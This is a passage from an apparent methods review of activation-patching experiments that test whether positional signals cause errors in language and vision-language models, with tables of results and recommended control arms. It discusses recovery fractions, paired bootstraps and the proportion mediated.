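Yu and colleagues next looked for channels (single dimensions of the residual stream) whose average value steadily rises or falls with the token index. They call the values in these channels positional hidden states. One such channel in Mistral-7B is channel 213. Subtracting 0.3 from it at the tokens of the 26th pair, in layers 15 to 20, raised attention to that pair above the level of the first pair. The same edit at the 36th pair also raised attention to that pair, even though the question wasn't about it. The channel therefore affects how much attention a pair receives, whether or not the pair contains the answer.

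Their remedy multiplies one such channel by a factor $s$ below 1, often 0 or −1. The scaled stream affects only the attention of the last token in the middle layers:

$$q_\ell = P\big(W_Q f(h_\ell, c, s)\big), \qquad K = P\big(W_K f(h, c, s)\big).$$

Here $f$ scales channel $c$ of the residual stream $h$, $\ell$ is the last token, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and $P$ applies the position embedding. The edit leaves the values unchanged.

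The table shows accuracy averaged over several positions of the relevant fact. In the first task, one of 20 documents contains the answer to a question. In the second, the model retrieves a value from a list of 140 pairs.

| Model | Documents, before | Documents, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.3 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 44.1 | 49.3 | 71.0 | 53.9 |
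| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 28.0 | 34.6 | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 56.8 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 92.5 |

The averages don't show that accuracy shifted from the beginning of the prompt towards the end. On the list of pairs, Qwen1.5-7B fell from 100 to 97.2 per cent when the relevant pair came first, but rose from 56.4 to 94.4 per cent when it came last. LLaMA-2-13B fell from 74.2 to 41.2 per cent at the beginning and gained nothing elsewhere. In Vicuna-7B, a factor above 1 made attention favour the beginning more strongly, and a negative factor moved it towards the end. This dependence on the size and sign of the edit is good evidence that the channel influences the bias.

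This edit is the same for every prompt, so it can't give the model information about where the answer is. Yu and colleagues chose the channel and the factor by their effect on 100 prompts of the key-value task, which makes the results on documents the fairer test. All eight models they studied improved on documents, by 1.4 to 9.3 points.

The search also complicates the claim that the edit works because the channel is positional. When Yu and colleagues dropped the requirement that a channel rise or fall steadily with the token index, the results on documents were identical in four of five models and slightly worse in the fifth. When they kept the requirement but chose the channel without the 100 prompts, LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma did slightly worse than with no edit. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a channel where the edit reduced errors, and only some of the channels that track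 position meet that condition.

For images, Assouel and colleagues strengthened a positional signal that was too weak to select the right object, whereas for text, Yu and colleagues weakened one that drew attention to the wrong part of the input. Anyone who suspects that position causes a model's errors should decide beforehand whether to expect a weak signal or a harmful bias, because strengthening the signal could make such a bias worse.

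### A patch that helps without a positional hypothesis

Replacing part of the residual stream can also reduce errors in cases where nobody attributes the improvement to position. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied why vision language models do better when a task is presented as text than as an image. For example, Qwen2-7B-VL counted words in a list with 79.3 per cent accuracy and objects in a picture with 70.9 per cent.

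They found that the vectors of image tokens gradually become more similar to those of the corresponding text, but only in later layers, after the model has already moved much of the information to other tokens. They therefore used a method known as back-patching:

1. Run the model on an image and a question, and store the residual stream at all the image tokens in a late layer.
2. Run it again on the same input, and insert the stored vectors at the same tokens in an earlier layer.
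3. Let the remaining layers process them a second time.

The donor and recipient have the same input, so the patch adds no information about the answer that the model didn't already have. Across five tasks and three models, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32 per cent of the gap with text. Nikankin and colleagues picked the best pair of layers for each model and task, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Extra processing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the same procedure on text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79 per cent of cases.

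The pattern across tasks provides no evidence that position was responsible. One task was to name the colour of an object given its place in a row, such as third from the left. Another was to judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral, which hardly depends on position.

| Model | Colour by place, image accuracy | Gain | Mood of the scene, image accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | 74.2% | 0.6 | 92.6% | 2.1 |
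| Pixtral-12B | 80.6% | 4.0 | 69.7% | 17.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.0% | 1.5 | 92.6% | 5.5 |

All three models gained more on the mood of the scene. Gemma had the most room to improve on places, where it scored 30 points lower on images than on text, but back-patching recovered only 1.5 of those points.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying the image tokens' vectors from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15 to 17 barely changed the output. This doesn't contradict the gains from back-patching, which moves late vectors to an early layer. If early and late vectors were interchangeable, back-patching should do nothing, but a simpler explanation is that the last layers of this 18-layer model no longer need much from the image tokens. Inserting the early vectors in the middle layers changed the output more, which fits that explanation.

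Those gains matter for the experiment on shared features because both interventions put vectors from a state that works better into one that works worse, and both close part of a gap. The prototypes that Assouel and colleagues inserted at layer 18 differ between cells, but they also share a component that comes from averaging over images with distinct features. This component might help the later layers regardless of which position the prototype encodes. The reported accuracies combine its effect with the effect of position.

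## Controls that separate position from everything else in the patch

When a patch corrects wrong answers, the improvement may come from the positional information it carries, from other information in the donor run, or simply from disturbing the model's activations. To separate these causes, an experimenter can run control arms, which repeat the patch on the same recipient inputs but change one aspect of the patch each time.

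| Control arm | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own vectors, written back | The patch repaired the answer, when a fault in the code changed it |
| A random direction of equal size | The content of the patch mattered, when any disturbance that large would have helped |
| A donor with its target in the wrong place | The position mattered, when any vector from a good run would have helped |
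| A donor with its target in the right place but with other colours and shapes | Position repaired the answer, when the donor supplied part of the answer |
| A donor from the same high-error condition | Good runs have a better positional signal, when being given the place was enough |
| The real patch, applied to runs the model already gets right | The patch makes the model more accurate, when it spoils as many answers as it corrects |

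### Patches with no content

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), Khan and colleagues checked their code with four edits that should leave the output unchanged: adding a vector of zeros, passing the vector through unchanged, replacing it with itself during the run, and replacing it with a stored copy. If only the stored copy changes the output, the fault is probably in how the code saves or reloads vectors.

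The same study compared each real patch with 32 random ones of the same length. A real patch with no special effect would beat all 32 by chance about once in 33 attempts.

Equal length doesn't always make the comparison fair. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) deleted about 20 positional features that a sparse autoencoder had found in an image model. These features were active on 14 to 31 per cent of tokens, whereas the median feature was active on fewer than 0.5 per cent. Deleting 20 features at random would have changed almost nothing, so as a control they chose random features that were active as often and as strongly as the positional ones. As a control for patching attention heads, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the set under study, at the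 same tokens.

Even a fair random patch is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so a random patch barely changes activations along the few directions that later layers use. Random noise can also cause its own failures. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted a name in GPT-2 Small's prompt with noise, a first-layer head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it. This didn't happen when they replaced the name with another name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states outside its normal range. A vector from a real run with the wrong content is therefore a more demanding control.

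### Right and wrong donors on the same recipient

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, found patches that beat a random control but failed a comparison between right and wrong donors. They studied nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses which of many small feedforward networks, called experts, will process each token. The models had to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. They measured the margin $M$, the log probability of the answer "incorrect" minus that of "correct", each averaged over the answer's tokens.

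Every problem came with a correct solution $C$ and an erroneous one $E$. Writing $M_{C\leftarrow E}$ for the margin when $E$ is the donor and $C$ the recipient, the average shift towards the donor's label is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(M_{C\leftarrow E} - M_C\big) - \big(M_{E\leftarrow C} - M_E\big)\Big].$$

A patch can score well on this measure without transferring any information about correctness. Suppose that $M_C = -1$ and $M_E = 1$, so the model classifies both solutions correctly, and that the patch damages the computation so badly that both margins become 0. Then $T = \tfrac{1}{2}[(0+1)-(0-1)] = 1$, although the patch has only erased the difference between the two margins.

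The remedy is to keep one recipient $r$ and patch it twice, with an erroneous donor $E'$ and a correct donor $C'$ from another problem:

$$D = M_{r\leftarrow E'} - M_{r\leftarrow C'}.$$

In the example, both patched margins are 0, so $D = 0$. Damage that doesn't depend on the donor's label cancels out.

When Du and colleagues replaced the router's scores in every layer, $T$ was positive in all nine models and exceeded the effect of a random change of the same size. Linear probes could also predict correctness from the router's scores in all eight models they probed. But $D$ was clearly above zero in only one model, and in six of the nine, the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval was less than 15 per cent of $T$. Replacing the residual stream in a single layer gave a positive $D$ for both kinds of recipient in eight models, so the test was sensitive enough to find an effect elsewhere.

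The same mistake can occur when testing a positional repair. If the experimenter patches only runs with wrong answers, any disturbance can only raise accuracy, so even a useless patch will seem to help a little. Comparing the effects of patching the correct position and a wrong position into each recipient run removes this bias.

Right and wrong donors may still differ in something besides the property of interest. Du and colleagues checked this with a placebo that compared two donors with the same label, one worded more like an erroneous step than the other. In six of the eight models they could test, the real label's effect met all their criteria for exceeding the placebo's. In OLMoE, the placebo's effect was about two thirds as large as the real label's, so wording may account for much of that model's result. In the caption task, a similar placebo could compare donors that have the target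 in the same cell but whose captions list the other objects in a different order.

The arm whose donor has the right position but different content needs a prediction in advance, because how to interpret its result depends on the hypothesis. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a donor that follows the same rule as the real one but contains different tokens, and requires the real donor to do better. If only position matters, however, the two should do equally well, so a donor with a yellow star in the right cell should help as much as one with a green triangle there.

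### Steering towards the answer that a probe decodes

Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes that could often recover the right action word when the model gave a wrong one. In a second experiment, they used the probes to correct the model's answers. Each prompt contained six nouns, each paired with an action word, and 256 tokens of code-like filler. The model had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns.

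1. Let the model answer, and call its answer $e$.
2. Use the probe to decode an answer $\hat c$ from the final token's residual stream $h$, at a layer chosen on separate trials.
3. Add a step from the prototype of the model's answer towards the prototype of the decoded answer, then run the remaining layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

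Here $\mu_c$ is the average residual stream over training trials whose correct answer is $c$. If the probe agrees with the model, the experimenter adds nothing. The procedure doesn't use the current trial's correct answer.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 0.168 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table shows six of them. The repaired rate is the share of wrong answers that the edit corrected, and the preserved rate is the share of right answers that stayed right. The last two columns give the repaired rates for a random direction of equal size and for a step towards the known correct answer (the gold target).

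| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired | Preserved | Repaired, random | Repaired, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
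| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Across all eight models, the random direction repaired 2% to 18% of the failures, while the gold target repaired 18% to 100%. The edit preserved 64% to 97% of the right answers.

If $b$ is the accuracy before the edit, $r$ the repaired rate and $k$ the preserved rate, the accuracy afterwards is

$$b\,k + (1-b)\,r.$$

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit corrected 31 per cent of the wrong answers, a gain of 21 points, but made 36 per cent of the right answers wrong, a loss of about 11.5 points. The net gain was therefore 9.5 points, less than half the gain from the corrections alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, the edit corrected 52 per cent of the wrong answers but added only 0.7 points, because the model made few errors to begin with.

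The random-direction control rules out the size of the disturbance as the explanation, but the patch might still help simply by pushing the model away from its wrong answer. With six words to choose from, a model that switches from a wrong answer to one of the other five at random will be right 20 per cent of the time. To measure this effect, an experimenter could steer towards a listed word that neither the model nor the probe chose.

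Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they repaired the prompt instead of the residual stream. Restating the decoded pair just before the question raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models. Restating a wrong pair in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by an average of 0.096, so the content of the restatement mattered.

Neither repair tests a positional explanation, because both lead the model towards the answer itself. The study is useful for a positional experiment because of its controls, especially the gold target.

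### A bad target or a weak site

A repair guided by a probe can fail because the probe predicted the wrong target or because changing the vector at that site has little influence on the answer. The gold-target arm distinguishes these causes by substituting the correct target while keeping the layer, token, strength and kind of direction the same. If the repair now works, the probe's target was the problem. A repair that still fails means that changing the vector at that site has too little influence on the answer, so a better probe would not help there.

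Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both had low repaired rates, 0.31 and 0.10, but for different reasons. With the correct target, the edit repaired 94 per cent of Qwen's failures, so the probe was the main limit. For DeepSeek it repaired only 18 per cent. If the probe's errors are independent of how easily a trial can be repaired, then

$$\text{repaired rate} \approx \text{share of failures with the right target} \times \text{gold-target ceiling}.$$

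By this rough estimate, Qwen's probe had the right target in 33 per cent of the failures (0.31/0.94) and DeepSeek's in 56 per cent (0.10/0.18). DeepSeek may therefore have had the better probe despite its worse repair.

A low ceiling applies only to one layer, one strength and one kind of direction, so other edits may still correct the errors. At the last layer, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the difference between the output vectors of the correct word and the model's word, and corrected 99 per cent of DeepSeek's failures. This edit supplies the answer directly, so it doesn't explain the errors, but it confirms that the code can change the output, which a patch that changes nothing can't confirm.

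A separate implementation shows how much the choice of site matters. With a fixed site, the gold target repaired only 13.0% to 37.8% of the failures in four small models outside the Pythia family, and the probe's target repaired at most 18.9%. Without the gold-target arm, the probe target's low repair rates could have looked like evidence that the models didn't hold the right answer.

Editing toward the gold target preserved every right answer in all eight models, but this follows from the formula. When the model is right, its answer and the gold target are the same, so the edit adds nothing. The share of right answers preserved is informative only if the edit changes the vectors in those runs.

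### Accuracy can return without positional structure

Mannes and colleagues tested whether an activation patch that restores performance also restores position. They studied vision transformers that divide a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of image patches and name its main object. In the recipient run, they shuffled the contents of the image patches but left the positional information in its original places in the grid. The donor run used the same photograph unshuffled. They copied the output of one attention or feedforward block at a time from the donor run to the recipient run.

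They measured accuracy and a score for spatial structure. The score is the rank correlation, across all pairs of patches, between how similar the two vectors are and how close the two patches are in the grid. The score is near 1 if closer patches consistently have more similar vectors, and near 0 if distance makes no difference.

In a model that adds a learned position vector to each image patch at the start, copying the output of the first feedforward block restored 80 to 83 per cent of the structure lost at the end of the network. Copying the output of the last attention block restored 97 to 100 per cent of the lost accuracy but little of the structure. Copying activations this close to the output probably just transfers the result of recognising the object. An experimenter who measured only accuracy could have concluded that this copying had restored the model's positional information.

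The patch that restored structure also needed a control, because vectors from the same picture carry its content as well as its layout. Mannes and colleagues therefore patched in vectors from different donors. They tested the first feedforward block of the model with learned position vectors and an attention block in the sixth layer of a model with RoPE. The table gives the structure scores after each patch.

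| Donor | Learned position vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | 0.715 | 0.486 |
| Another image, same positions | 0.732 | 0.484 |
| The same image, positions shuffled | 0.260 | 0.196 |

Changing the image barely affected the structure, but shuffling the positions removed most of it. In the model with learned position vectors, changing the image reduced accuracy from 48.3 to 0.6 per cent. The patch restored the layout but destroyed the content needed to name the object, which is strong evidence that the structure score reflects position.

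A fourth donor, the average over the whole dataset, gave a score of 0.56 in the same model. Much like the prototypes in the caption experiments, it contains no information about any particular picture, but it still restored much of the structure.

These patches connect position with structure. To connect it with accuracy, Mannes and colleagues took otherwise normal runs and swapped the positional features found by the sparse autoencoder. Swapping them with the features of the same patch in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between patches of one image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more than that in the three models they tested. Deleting the features lowered it by 16 to 22 points, so a wrong position reduced accuracy more than a missing one. The pair of swaps is a good model for a positional control because both insert real features of the same kind, and only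 one changes the position they encode. But these edits disrupt runs that work, so they don't test what causes the models' ordinary errors.

### The missing arms of the binding-error experiment

For low-entropy images, Assouel and colleagues report accuracy only with and without the patch to the ID selection heads. The experiment needs several more arms, which should all use the same recipient images and, except where noted, the same heads. The prototypes should come from other images. In the table, "right cell" means the cell that contains the missing object.

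| What the experimenter inserts | Expected if weak position IDs cause the errors | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own head outputs | No answer changes | The code has a fault |
| Random changes of equal size | Few repairs | The disturbance itself helps |
| The high-entropy prototype for a wrong cell | The model describes the object in that cell | If accuracy rises, something other than the place helps. If answers don't change, the heads have little control over the choice |
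| The recipient's own outputs, plus the average difference between high- and low-entropy runs over all cells | Little or no gain | Something common to all high-entropy runs helps, whatever the position |
| Outputs from one high-entropy run with the right cell but another colour and shape | A gain, with the recipient's own colours and shapes in the answers | If the donor's colour or shape appears, the patch carries content |
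| The low-entropy prototype for the right cell | A smaller gain than with the high-entropy prototype | If the gains are equal, supplying the place is enough |
| The high-entropy prototype for the right cell, in runs already answered correctly | Nearly all answers stay right | If many change, the overall gain hides damage |

Another control should patch the same number of other heads in the same layers, using each head's own prototype for the correct cell. If this repairs as many answers as patching the ID selection heads, the effect isn't specific to those heads.

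For the wrong-cell control, the experimenter should insert the position of a cell whose object shares neither colour nor shape with the missing one. In a low-entropy 3×3 image, four of the eight other objects qualify. If the missing object is a green triangle and the inserted cell holds a red square, an output of "red square" shows that the model followed the inserted position, while "red triangle" suggests a mixture of two objects. The caption has already described the red square, so the patch must also overcome the model's tendency not to repeat itself. If the patch fails on low-entropy images, the experimenter should try it on high-entropy ones. If it fails there too, the patched site probably has only a weak effect. If it succeeds, that would suggest that low-entropy images interfere with the model's use of the index.

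The common-difference control tests whether high-entropy prototypes help through something they all share. It adds only the difference between the two conditions, which keeps the recipient's own position. Inserting one average over all the cells would be a poor test because it would erase that position along with everything else. Adding the difference works only if position and the shared component are roughly additive, so the experimenter should check that a probe can still read the original cell after the edit.

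**Donors from the same condition.** Patching in the low-entropy prototype tests whether images with distinct features provide anything that low-entropy images don't. If both prototypes produce equal gains, the positional explanation could still be correct. Low-entropy images might produce a good index on most runs and an index that points to the wrong cell on the rest, and averaging the runs into a prototype would hide the difference.

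Single donors can test whether the index is worse in failed runs, as the positional explanation claims. The experimenter takes two low-entropy runs, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and patches each into the same failed recipient. Both donors have the target in the same cell as the recipient's target, so the answer's location gives neither an advantage. If the successful donor repairs many more answers than the failed one, the index is worse in failed runs. If both repair equally many, the patch probably helps by disturbing the run. If neither repairs many but the high-entropy prototype does, the prototype may be compensating for a fault later in the model. The donors should not share the recipient's missing colour or shape, and the experimenter should compare the lengths of their vectors, since a successful run might differ only in having a stronger signal.

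The published accuracies don't show how many wrong answers the patch corrected, because it may also have made some right answers wrong. The patch raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 51.2 to 62.3 per cent. It corrected 23 per cent of the wrong answers if it preserved every right one, but 33 per cent if it preserved only 90 per cent of the right ones. In the second case, position would account for more of the errors than the net gain suggests, but the damage to right answers would also need an explanation.

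The patch with the correct cell's prototype is a gold-target arm, so its gain is a ceiling for this method at these heads. A probe-guided arm would instead use a linear probe to decode the cell from the residual stream before the ID selection heads act, for example at the commas in the caption, and insert that cell's prototype. If this repaired nearly as many answers as the gold target, the model would usually have had the information to find the object but failed to turn it into a usable index. If only the gold target worked, the next step would be to check the probe's accuracy on failed runs, because the position might be missing from those vectors or present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

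## Reading a partial recovery

In every model that Assouel and colleagues patched, accuracy on images with shared features rose but stayed below accuracy on images with distinct features. The usual summary of such a result is the recovery fraction, which divides the gain from the patch by the gap between the good and the bad condition:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{bad}}}{A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}}.$$

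This is the rescaled logit difference with accuracy $A$ in place of logits. For Qwen2-VL on the 3×3 grid, $R$ is (0.94 − 0.89)/(0.99 − 0.89), or 50 per cent.

### The same gain can be a large or a small fraction

The table gives the fraction for each published result. The two Qwen2-VL rows come from Assouel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, and the other four come from the 2026 version. The last column shows the gain divided by all the errors on low-entropy images instead of by the gap.

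| Model | Gap in points | Gain in points | Recovery fraction | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 3×3 grid | 10 | 5 | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL, 4×4 grid | 20 | 11 | 55% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.8 | 4.6 | 11% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 33.8 | 10.4 | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.2 | 11.1 | 50% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7 | 11.1 | 29% | 23% |

Both Qwen2.5-VL models gained 11.1 points. This was half of the gap for the 3B model but under a third for the 7B model, which did much worse on the low-entropy images to begin with. A report should give both the gain and the fraction of the gap recovered, because the patch looks more effective in the smaller model if readers see only the fractions, and equally effective in both if they see only the gains.

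On the 4×4 grid, Qwen2-VL made 41 errors per 100 low-entropy images and 21 per 100 high-entropy images, so closing half of the gap would remove only about a quarter of the low-entropy errors. The recovery fraction excludes the 21 errors that occur even with high-entropy images. Some of those may also be positional, since sixteen objects are hard to tell apart by place, and a prototype made from the same images is unlikely to repair them.

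The denominator also depends on how the experimenter creates the bad condition. Zhang and Nanda patched feedforward blocks in GPT-2 XL while it completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The largest effect was two to five times as large when they added noise to the landmark's name as when they replaced it with another name. A recovery fraction therefore depends on both the patch and the pair of conditions, so fractions from different pairs are hard to compare.

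### How precise the fraction is

The accuracies on the 3×3 grid each come with an error of ±0.01. If these are independent standard errors of size $s$, and $G$ is the gap, the standard error of the fraction is approximately

$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{s}{G}\sqrt{1 + R^2 + (1-R)^2}.$$

With $s$ = 0.01, $G$ = 0.10 and $R$ = 0.5, this comes to 0.12. The 50 per cent recovery therefore has a standard error of about 12 points and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 26 to 74 per cent. The 4×4 grid has twice the gap but also twice the error, so its 55 per cent is no more precise. The two fractions are indistinguishable. Even without sampling error, rounding the accuracies to two decimals would allow any value from 40 to 60 per cent for the smaller grid.

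These figures may overstate the uncertainty. With 4,050 trials, an accuracy of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.005. If the printed values are half-widths of 95 per cent intervals, the standard error of the fraction drops to about 6 percentage points. Among the four later models, the two Qwen2.5-VL models have fractions of 50 and 29 per cent. Even with just the 1,600 trials of the 2×2 set, these would have standard errors of about 5 and 4 points, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

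The formula also treats the patched and unpatched accuracies as independent, although both come from the same images and most answers don't change. If the patch repaired 5 answers in 100 and spoiled none, the gain would have a standard error of 0.34 points over 4,050 trials. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate images gives 0.62 points. A bootstrap over paired trials avoids this mistake:

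1. Draw low-entropy images at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and keep each image's patched and unpatched answers together.
2. Draw high-entropy images in the same way.
3. Compute $R$ from these images.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the values.

The bootstrap also accounts for the skew in a ratio whose denominator is uncertain. The 4,050 trials in the binding-error data contain only 81 combinations of object and cell, with 50 trials each. If some combinations are much harder than others, the experimenter should resample whole combinations instead of single images. The high-entropy runs supply both the prototypes and the value of $A_{\text{good}}$. Building the prototypes from one half of those runs and measuring accuracy on the other half avoids using the same runs for both.

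### The proportion mediated

Statisticians have used nearly the same ratio for decades and have learned to distrust it. In mediation analysis, the proportion mediated is the share of a cause's total effect that passes through a mediator. *manymome*, which describes a software package for such analyses, writes it as

$$\frac{ab}{ab + c'},$$

where $a$ is the effect of the cause on the mediator, $b$ the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and $c'$ the direct effect. If $ab$ is 3 and $c'$ is −1, the total effect is 2 and the proportion is 150 per cent, which can't be a share of anything. The package therefore calculates the ratio only if all the effects have the same sign.

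*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* found that over a third of the studies it reviewed reported the ratio anyway. In 21 of the studies that reported it, the sample was smaller than 500, the size below which the ratio was unstable in an earlier simulation. According to the review, the ratio can also look impressive when the effects are too small to matter.

An extreme case comes from *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*. For one liver enzyme, the estimated proportion mediated was 38.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −65.6 to 77.1 per cent. The total effect was only −0.0019 and the indirect effect was −0.0033, so dividing the indirect effect by the total effect would have given 174 per cent.

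One remedy is to avoid dividing by the total effect. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* compares the proportion mediated with alternatives, including the indirect effect in standard deviations of the outcome. A patching experiment can likewise avoid the division by reporting the gain in points with its own interval. Small denominators are not much of a concern in the binding-error experiments, because the smallest gap is 10 points.

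Standard mediation analysis computes an indirect effect by setting the mediator to the value it would have had for the same individual under the other condition. The edits instead use a prototype, which is an average over other images and may be cleaner than the signal in any single run. The recovery fraction is therefore not strictly a proportion mediated, and it could exceed 100 per cent even if every accuracy were measured exactly.

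### Recoveries above 100 per cent and below zero

Some components of a model consistently make its answers worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can seem to recover more than 100 per cent of the performance if it restores the helpful components but not the harmful ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in the good run because one head adds 4 and another subtracts 1. In the bad run, neither head has any effect and the lead is 0. Restoring only the helpful head recovers 133 per cent, and restoring only the harmful one recovers −33 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging how complete an explanation is.

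Recovery ratios can also be unreliable for a purely numerical reason, which is that the gap they are divided by may be close to zero. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the missing value in new rows. In one task, the value to predict was the square of the sum of fifty features. Replacing half of the features with random values changed the average prediction by only about −0.05, because positive and negative changes cancelled. Dividing by this gap sometimes produced large recovery percentages, but the peaks moved when the random seed changed. Shifting ten features by a fixed amount instead gave a usable gap of −1.81.

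Even with the usable gap, two of the three attention heads had their largest deviations in the wrong direction, at −25.5 and −18.5 per cent. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the good activations no longer fitted the rest of the bad computation by those layers. In a different task, removing the label block, the position from which the model reads its prediction, changed the prediction from 4.12 to −0.32, a drop equal to 108 per cent of the original value. They attribute the excess over 100 per cent to the change of sign and don't treat it as evidence of an especially strong effect.

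A 50 per cent recovery is suspicious if the measure is the logit difference. If the right answer trails by 3 logits in the bad run and leads by 3 in the good one, a patch that merely removes the model's preference brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any indiscriminate damage raises the logit difference in this way, because the bad run favours the wrong answer. They recommend checking the two answers' scores separately. Accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, since a model with no preference among nine objects is rarely right.

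### Repaired and broken answers

On the 4×4 grid, Qwen2-VL went from 59 to 70 right answers per 100. The net change of 11 has many possible compositions:

| Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right afterwards | Repaired rate | Preserved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 70 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 9 | 70 | 49% | 85% |
| 41 | 30 | 70 | 100% | 49% |

The recovery fraction is 55 per cent in every row. The bottom row is unlikely, but the published accuracies don't exclude it. The difference between the other two rows matters for the positional explanation. If the patch repaired 20 answers, nearly half of the errors respond to better positional information, and the experimenter has to explain the 9 new errors. Perhaps the prototype erased something the model needed from the caption, or the model had been finding those objects without the position ID.

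The experimenter can count both kinds of change from the stored answers alone. The model should output its most probable answer each time. If it samples answers at random instead, some will change between runs even without a patch, and the experimenter should subtract this background rate.

### Errors that the patch leaves in place

Perhaps only some of the errors are positional, in which case the patch should correct those by a wide margin and barely affect the rest. Accuracy can't show this pattern because it records only whether the right answer scored highest.

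Suppose that in four failed runs the right answer trails by 0.5, 1, 3 and 4 logits. One patch adds 2 logits in every run and repairs the two with the smallest gaps. Another adds 5 logits in two of the runs, repairing both, and nothing in the others. Both patches repair half of the failures, but only the second result suggests two kinds of error. With the first patch, position contributes equally to every run, and the size of the gap determines which answers change. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that an all-or-nothing measure may attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution pushes the answer past the threshold.

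The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by plotting the change in logit difference for each failed run and seeing whether the values form one cluster or two. As a separate check, the experimenter can record which object the feature retrieval heads mostly attended to in each failed run before patching. If only some errors are positional, the repairs should be concentrated among the runs in which these heads attended mostly to the wrong object.

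### A weak prototype or a weak site

An imprecise prototype can leave positional errors in place. To check for this, the experimenter can insert the prototypes into runs on high-entropy images, where the model's own positional signal is good. If this lowered accuracy on the 4×4 grid from 79 to 70 per cent, the prototypes themselves would be causing errors, and nobody could expect the patched low-entropy runs to reach 79. The experimenter can also vary the number of donor runs averaged into each prototype. If recovery is still rising between 100 and 300 donors, part of the shortfall comes from noise in the prototypes.

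More donors don't help if averaging removes the information. Gupta and colleagues tried to steer TabPFN with the average difference between rows whose value included a product of two features and rows whose value didn't. The average was about 300 times shorter than the differences in single rows, and adding it to new rows had almost no effect. It was still fairly stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between averages from two separate sets of rows. A prototype can therefore be reproducible even if it has lost most of the information in each run. Comparing the prototype with single donors that have the same target position would reveal this loss. Assouel and colleagues attribute the small gain in LLaVA-1.5 7B to imprecise donor signals, and these tests would check that explanation directly.

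A precise prototype can also fail because its site controls only part of the decision. The patches in the binding-error experiments targeted the correct cell, so their gains are upper limits on what patching the chosen sites can achieve with a correct target. The wrong-cell control, run on high-entropy images, measures how strongly a site determines the answer. If the model follows the inserted cell in only 60 per cent of runs, other parts of the model can override the site, and even a perfect signal there would leave some errors. The key swap in Llama 3.1-8B made the alternative answer more probable but not the most probable, as expected from partial control.

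Another test is to patch more heads. Assouel and colleagues patched the top 50, 100 and 200 ID selection heads in their experiment on ordinary photographs. Running the same series on low-entropy images would show whether recovery levels off or keeps rising as the patch includes more heads.

### A signal spread over tokens, layers or samples

Patching one place recovers little if the model keeps the information in many places. In the TabPFN study, for example, the value to predict was $a \cdot b + c$. The researchers corrupted the feature $b$, then restored the uncorrupted activation at one sequence position at a time.

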